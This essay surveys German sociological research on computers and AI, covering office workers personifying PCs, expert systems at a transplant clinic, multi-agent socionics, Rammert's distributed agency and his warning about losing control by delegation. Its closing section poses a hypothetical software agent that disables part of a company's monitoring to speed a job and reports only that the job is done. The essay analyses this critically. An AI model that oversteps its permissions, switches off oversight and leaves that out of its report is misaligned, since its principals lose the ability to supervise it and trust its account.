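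A research project in Bremen found the same combination in ordinary offices. Leithäuser, Löchel and colleagues (1995) describe the project in *Der alltägliche Zauber einer digitalen Technik* (The Everyday Magic of a Digital Technology). The federal research ministry funded it from October 1990 to October 1993. The researchers held interviews and group discussions based on a psychoanalytic model, and a psychoanalyst supervised their interpretations.

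*Vom Schein der Selbsttätigkeit zur Illusion von Selbständigkeit* (From the Appearance of Self-Activity to the Illusion of Independence; Tietel, 1996) quotes from the discussions with clerical staff in Bremen's public service. One woman urged the PC to come on and support her, and another scolded it for being unwilling. They enjoyed being praised by a learning program. They also giggled throughout. Tietel concludes that people knowingly personify the computer and never doubt that it is a machine.

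Some remarks were more anxious. Participants spoke of "cracking" the computer like an opponent, and one woman said she had to master it "ideologically or morally" as well as technically. Participants rarely credited it openly with a will. The woman who scolded her PC also feared that colleagues would talk to each other less, since she now produced her letters from start to finish herself and no longer had contact with her typist. Her fear resembles the weakened community of the pigeon club and has little to do with whether anyone takes the computer for a person.

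Trainers often had beginners assemble a computer from parts and look under the case, so that they would see it was only circuit boards and cables. Joerges's son had learned in a similar way. If people personify the machine while knowing what it is, as Tietel's finding suggests, such lessons may improve their understanding without changing how they talk.

Sociologists disagreed about how to treat this kind of talk. Joerges, and Wehner and Rammert in the 1990 volume, had warned colleagues against turning popular metaphors about the computer into theory. Leithäuser and colleagues replied that this caution could lead researchers to discard a valuable source, because they thought the fantasies were partly about the computer itself. They distinguished projection, in which people read their inner life into almost any object, as they do with an inkblot, from evocation, in which the particular structure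 of an object brings out some ideas and not others.

The distinction is reasonable, but discussions about PCs alone cannot show that it applies. Tietel supposes that people whose other devices malfunctioned would simply be annoyed and think about whom to call for a repair, but plenty of drivers plead with a car that won't start. Joerges's demand for comparison is fair on this point.

Later interviews by folklorists in Hamburg come a little closer to meeting it, because they covered technology in general. Herlyn (2008), in *Computer im Alltag* (Computers in Everyday Life), analysed 94 biographical interviews with city dwellers from service occupations, broadly defined. The computer was especially important in nearly all of them. People repeatedly used similar figures of speech that gave it the traits of a "non-human being" with its own character, and they described strategies for handling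 it. Herlyn reads some of their criticism as a wish to win back power for human beings. Because he treats all this as a way of speaking, his study is better evidence of how people make sense of computers than of what they believe about them.

### Unplanned uses in the age of chatbots

Chatbot makers now supply the conversation that ELIZA's users had to read into the program. Chatbots are also a good test of Rammert's view of users because they accept almost any request. OpenAI, for example, did not tie ChatGPT to a particular task when it released the chatbot as a research preview in November 2022.

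*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used software to classify a sample of more than a million conversations. Some of the researchers worked at OpenAI, which supplied the data. Between mid-2024 and mid-2025, the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53 to more than 70 per cent. Practical guidance, information and writing together made up nearly 80 per cent of conversations, and self-expression made up a small share. Early users were disproportionately men, but that gap had narrowed dramatically. This suggests that the small differences Rammert's team found among users in 1991 were a better guide to the future than the shortage of women at the time.

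The results support Rammert in one respect, because people extended their use of the chatbot from work to the rest of their lives faster than they expanded it at work. Most conversations also fall into a few familiar kinds, as with Eckert's conventional users. It is harder to tell from such figures whether people still invent uses. A pigeon breeder's request for a training plan is counted as "practical guidance", and if only a few hundred people do something new, it won't show up in the percentages. Finding such uses would take case studies like those of 1991.

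The early phase that Rammert describes may also work differently now. A manufacturer in 1988 could hardly learn that a club was timing pigeons on its machine, and it could not change the machine after selling it. The company behind a chatbot can sort millions of conversations and change the program for everyone overnight. It can adopt an unplanned use as a feature, or block it, while it is still new.

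## From expert systems to software agents

In the 1990s Rammert moved from home computers to artificial intelligence. In March 1996 a technology-assessment journal reviewed a volume he had edited, *Soziologie und künstliche Intelligenz* (Sociology and Artificial Intelligence). In 1998 he, Schlese, Wehner and Weingarten published *Wissensmaschinen* (Knowledge Machines), a study of expert systems in which Rammert again asked who gives a technology its form.

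Rammert and his colleagues belonged to a research network that assessed the consequences of AI. They observed four projects, in two large industrial companies, an insurance group and a heart transplant clinic, and also helped with the development. In 2019 he recalled that the organisations behind such projects had hoped for more than a convenient tool. The only specialist who knows how to keep a production line running can bargain with an employer. If a program contained that knowledge, the organisation would own it and might eventually manage without the specialist.

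### Turning expertise into rules

People often cannot explain how they do what they do well. *Nicht-explizites Wissen in Soziologie und Sozionik* (Non-Explicit Knowledge in Sociology and Socionics; Rammert, 2000) starts from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who used the example of recognizing faces. Most of us can pick out a friend in a crowd but could not write instructions that would let a stranger do it. Developers of expert systems tried to limit this problem by choosing a narrow field, such as heart disease or the faults of one type of machine, and collecting specialists' rules of thumb as well as textbook facts.

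The developers began by questioning the specialists and writing down the facts and rules they heard. At the transplant clinic, they needed to know which findings made an operation urgent, which suggested that the patient's immune system would tolerate the heart, and which personal circumstances made lasting success more likely. Rammert remarks that they did this without any knowledge of social research and treated what the specialists knew as raw material to dig out.

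Suppose a surgeon says that an older patient is usually a weaker candidate, unless he is in good shape otherwise. To program this rule, the developers need a specific age and a definition of good shape. Rammert's team went through the records of all the sessions and repeatedly found this pattern. The surgeons spoke ambiguously because experience had taught them to, the developers insisted on one meaning because they could not program two, and the surgeons eventually settled on one. Rammert calls this an asymmetric translation, in which both professions contributed but the developers decided which contributions counted. The developers adopted some of the surgeons' rules, redefined others and added some of their own, so the finished program was not a copy of the surgeons' expertise.

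Rammert assumes that the surgeons' ambiguity was justified. Some of it probably was, but a doctor who cannot say why one patient comes before another may just be inconsistent. If so, the developers' stubbornness did some good.

The team also found that AI theory mattered less than the public debate suggested. Developers were motivated by one or another school of AI research and cited it to justify their work, but little of it ended up in the programs. Rammert used this finding to argue against the idea that technology is simply applied science.

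### Four outcomes

Only one of the four systems did the job its buyers wanted. One industrial company had a program for configuring some 700 car parts, which was meant to advise on sales and help plan production. Its advice was no good, and employees ended up using it to print consultation results and invoices. The transplant clinic gave up its scheduling system, but the surgeon who had helped develop it kept it to check his own decisions for gaps and mistakes.

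At the insurance group, the system succeeded as a means of rationalising clerical work, which Rammert attributes to management's clear superiority. At the other industrial company, where employees had a formal say in decisions, organised workers were strong enough to have the maintenance system rejected.

In 2000 Rammert had explained success differently. He wrote that an expert system worked only if its written rules did not clash with accepted practice, if it left enough of the profession's unwritten rules alone, and if people had room to renegotiate and try out how they would use it. (The printed text reverses the third condition, apparently by mistake, since he goes on to say that no system runs without such experiments.) These conditions fit the clinic well, but they fit the insurer less well if management could simply impose the program. "Success" may also mean different things in the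 two accounts, because a system can save an insurer money while the clerks work around its weaknesses.

The four cases differ in industry, task and balance of power, so it is impossible to tell which difference decided the outcome. Technical quality cannot have been the only factor, however, because the workers' organisation stopped one system and a surgeon found a use for another that his clinic had abandoned.

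The workers' position would probably be weaker today. In the 1990s a company needed its specialists both to explain their work and to use the program. A developer who trains a model on manuals, fault reports and other existing text may need them only as users.

### The transplant queue

Before the program, the clinic kept its waiting list in a card box, with one card per patient. Doctors changed the order by moving a card. The program was supposed to make the order objective.

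Suppose three patients are on a waiting list. Anna has waited longest. Bernd has waited less, but a surgeon who has just seen him thinks he is getting worse. Clemens is a member of the Bundestag, the German parliament. If the list is kept in a card box, the surgeon can move Bernd ahead of Anna, and someone else can move Clemens ahead of both. The box contains no record of either reason. A program needs a rule for each move, and the two rules raise quite different problems.

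For Bernd, the developers must find out how much worse a patient has to look before his condition outweighs Anna's longer wait. The surgeon may judge this reliably without being able to state the rule. For Clemens, the rule is easy to write. Rammert's example is that members of parliament move up five places, which he says was unacceptable and still is. Other considerations were both hard to state and unacceptable as written rules, such as how much a patient's age or unhealthy habits should count and how much weight to give to competition from neighbouring clinics.

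Language models have since removed much of the obstacle in Bernd's case, because developers no longer have to extract rules from a surgeon and write them into the program. A model can learn from case reports in which doctors weighed one thing against another without stating a rule, so a surgeon's "usually" doesn't have to be turned into a strict rule.

This also removes much of what Rammert meant by unequal translation, though developers still decide what counts as a right answer. In diagnosis, they can compare the system's answer with what the patient turned out to have. They have no such check when the system ranks patients on a waiting list. Even a perfect forecast of how long Anna and Bernd would live with and without a new heart would not settle whether the clinic should favour the patient in greater danger or the one who would gain more years.

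AI has not solved the problem in Clemens's case and could make it harder to see. If developers trained a model on the clinic's past decisions, the model could learn to favour prominent patients without anyone having written that down. With the old expert system, the clinic at least had to look at the sentence stating that preference.

I think Rammert is too kind to the card box here. He concedes that patients could not see how it worked, but says that the doctors followed implicit rules of fairness, negotiated case by case, and that the clinic had managed better that way. Anna might disagree. If practitioners cannot defend a practice in writing, perhaps they should give it up, in which case the program's failure was useful. Priorities can also, in principle, be written down. Germany's Transplantation Act of 1997 requires rules for allocating organs that reflect medical knowledge, in particular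 the prospects of success and urgency. Politicians could agree on those two criteria in public, but they could hardly have agreed in public on a bonus for politicians.

The surgeon's private use of the program avoided the problem. He remained responsible for each decision, and the clinic did not have to adopt any of the program's rules.

### Societies of programs

An expert system gathers the knowledge of a field in one program. By the 1990s computer scientists were also building multi-agent systems, which divide a task among many programs that have to cooperate because each can do only part of the work. Socionics (Sozionik) was a German research field that used sociological models to design such systems, much as engineers in bionics borrow from living things. Malsch, Florian and colleagues thought the approach was obviously attractive because social systems perform and adapt far better than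 any individual human being or organism. They were less sure that future algorithms could be built from the same elements as social systems.

Designers of software agents liked to use the scientific community as a model, because scientists produce new knowledge without a central office that sets a common goal, assigns tasks or judges all the results. They also tried markets, auctions and informal exchanges. Each agent had explicit rules, but its behaviour depended on its own state, the state of the other agents and which of them it happened to meet, so the designer could not know the result in advance.

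Rammert saw that people who work together rely on many unspoken conventions, which designers could not assume in their programs. This has changed more than he could have expected, because agents built on language models have picked up many such conventions from human writing. They can usually tell, for example, that someone who wants a hotel near the station doesn't mean the most expensive one.

Designers of software agents also borrowed the idea of delegation. German firms have long given trusted employees a power called *Prokura* to sign binding contracts in the firm's name. The person who delegates is the principal, and the one who does the task is the agent. Rammert (2008) writes in *Where the action is* that a business agent or a spy has to keep to the principal's general aims but can choose suitable actions. This freedom makes an agent useful, but it also creates the principal–agent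 problem. The principal cannot watch every choice, so the agent may do something the principal would not have approved.

The usual worry about human agents is self-interest, as when a firm's buyer accepts gifts from a supplier. A software agent has no such interest, but it can still depart from what its user meant, for example by taking an instruction too literally or by learning a rule that no longer serves the purpose. Rammert recommended in 2000 that people keep testing learning systems against their original goals, but added that people might also decide to adopt the new goals that had emerged in the process. Adopting new goals is realistic, but it makes failure harder to recognise. If my travel agent program keeps offering me city breaks and I stop wanting to go to the mountains, it's hard to say whether it has served me well or changed what I ask for.

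This work led to Rammert's idea of distributed agency, in which an action is spread over people, machines and programs. He argued for it in *Technik als verteilte Aktion* (2002) (Technology as Distributed Action) and later papers. His standard example is a flight that takes 240 tourists to Tenerife. Pilots, air traffic controllers, the autopilot and many other systems each do part of the flying. Rammert sorts the technical parts into five levels: passive (a hammer), semi-active (a record player), reactive (heating that adapts to the temperature), pro-active (a car's stabilising system) and cooperative (mobile robots that coordinate themselves). He thinks the word "agency" is worth using only for devices that can behave in more than one way, and he does not say that they have intentions. In *Technik und Handeln* (Technology and Action), Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer ask whether sociologists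 should reserve "action" for the intended behaviour of conscious human beings. Joerges had refused to call computers actors because most of them work where nobody interacts with them as a partner. Rammert's scale does not depend on such interaction. The brakes of a high-speed train, which monitor their own condition and coordinate with one another, rank near the top although no passenger ever deals with them. His term therefore avoids Joerges's objection, but it means much less than "actor" does in ordinary speech.

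As one illustration, Rammert wrote in 2000 that a translation program without a competent user was a fiction, as much as a translator without a dictionary. Today, however, someone who reads no Chinese can get a usable German version of a Chinese letter from a chatbot. The user contributes little, but human translators still contribute a lot through the texts on which developers trained the model. The action is therefore spread over people who are absent and unaware of it. Sociologists still use the concept. Schrape (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Social Action*, applies it to current AI and regards the spread of AI as a joint change in technology and society, not one driven by technology alone.

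### A forecast and its wording

In 2019 Rammert recalled predicting, in a lecture about twenty years earlier, that AI would become interactive, distributed and embodied. He thought all three predictions had come true. The earliest printed version appears to be his 2003 working paper *Die Zukunft der künstlichen Intelligenz* (The Future of Artificial Intelligence), but its subtitle uses the words "embodied", "distributed" and "hybrid". He kept those words when he reprinted the essay in his 2007 book.

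The difference matters because "interactive" describes what a machine can do, so someone could have checked in 2019 whether machines had become more interactive. "Hybrid" is mainly Rammert's name for a way of looking at people and technology together. The 2003 abstract outlines a hybrid perspective that covers relations among people, among things and between the two, with robots and intelligent transport as examples. A forecast that AI will be hybrid could hardly fail, because any technology that people use is hybrid in this sense. The abstract does discuss interactivity between people and things, so Rammert did not invent the idea afterwards, but the later version of the forecast is neater.

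The forecast was good. Hundreds of millions of people now talk to AI, and developers run language models as teams of agents that pass work to one another. Socionics researchers, however, expected clever results from many simple, specialised programs, whereas the agents in a team today are often copies of one very large, general model. Embodiment has come more slowly. Driverless taxis carry passengers in some cities, but most people still encounter AI as text on a screen.

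### Losing control by delegation

Rammert ended his 2019 article with a warning about systems that learn. At first, he wrote, power stays with the people who give the orders and set the limits. But a system may start to change its own rules while carrying out its task, for reasons nobody can follow, and may draw on vast amounts of data about human behaviour. It could then gain more power to shape events than we have, without our noticing and while still acting on our behalf.

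He expected several kinds of power to shift. If a system delivers a ready-made ranking of possible goals, its users no longer really set those goals. If the consequences of its actions become too complex, they can no longer intervene. And if people lose the skill to judge its decisions, they can no longer supervise it. He thought we might let this happen out of convenience. He was certain that AI would not take control consciously or *eigenmächtig*, on its own authority, as it does in science fiction films.

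To test both claims, suppose a company asks a software agent to make an overnight job run faster. The agent finds that the company's monitoring program slows the job down, takes the request as permission to switch off part of the monitoring, and does so. In the morning it reports only that the job is done.

Rammert's warning covers part of this. The company loses some control while the agent works on its behalf, and the staff may well not notice, because they would have to be monitoring the agent to do so.

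The causes Rammert named fit this case less well. The agent goes too far within a single assignment after one loosely worded request, even if the staff have not become too comfortable or forgotten their trade. Rammert pictured a slow surrender over years, which would be harder to spot because no single night would stand out.

Whether his certainty that AI will not take control by itself is justified depends on what *eigenmächtig* means. If he means that no machine will spontaneously decide to rule, the overnight job doesn't contradict him. But *eigenmächtig* is an everyday German word for doing something without permission. An employee who switched off the security cameras because they slowed down the work would be acting *eigenmächtig*, even if he wanted nothing more than to work faster. In that sense, the agent in the example reduces human control without permission, on a small scale. This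 possibility follows from Rammert's own account of delegation, because an agent that is free to choose the means can, without any wish for power, choose one that removes its principal's supervision.

Responsibility can still be assigned when agency is distributed, because the duty to prevent harm doesn't fall evenly on every participant. Rammert, by contrast, concluded in 2019 that one could hardly attribute the consequences of a design to individual actors any more. The overnight job does go wrong through several contributions, namely the vague request, the agent's access to the monitoring program and its choice of means. But the company worded the request and granted the access.
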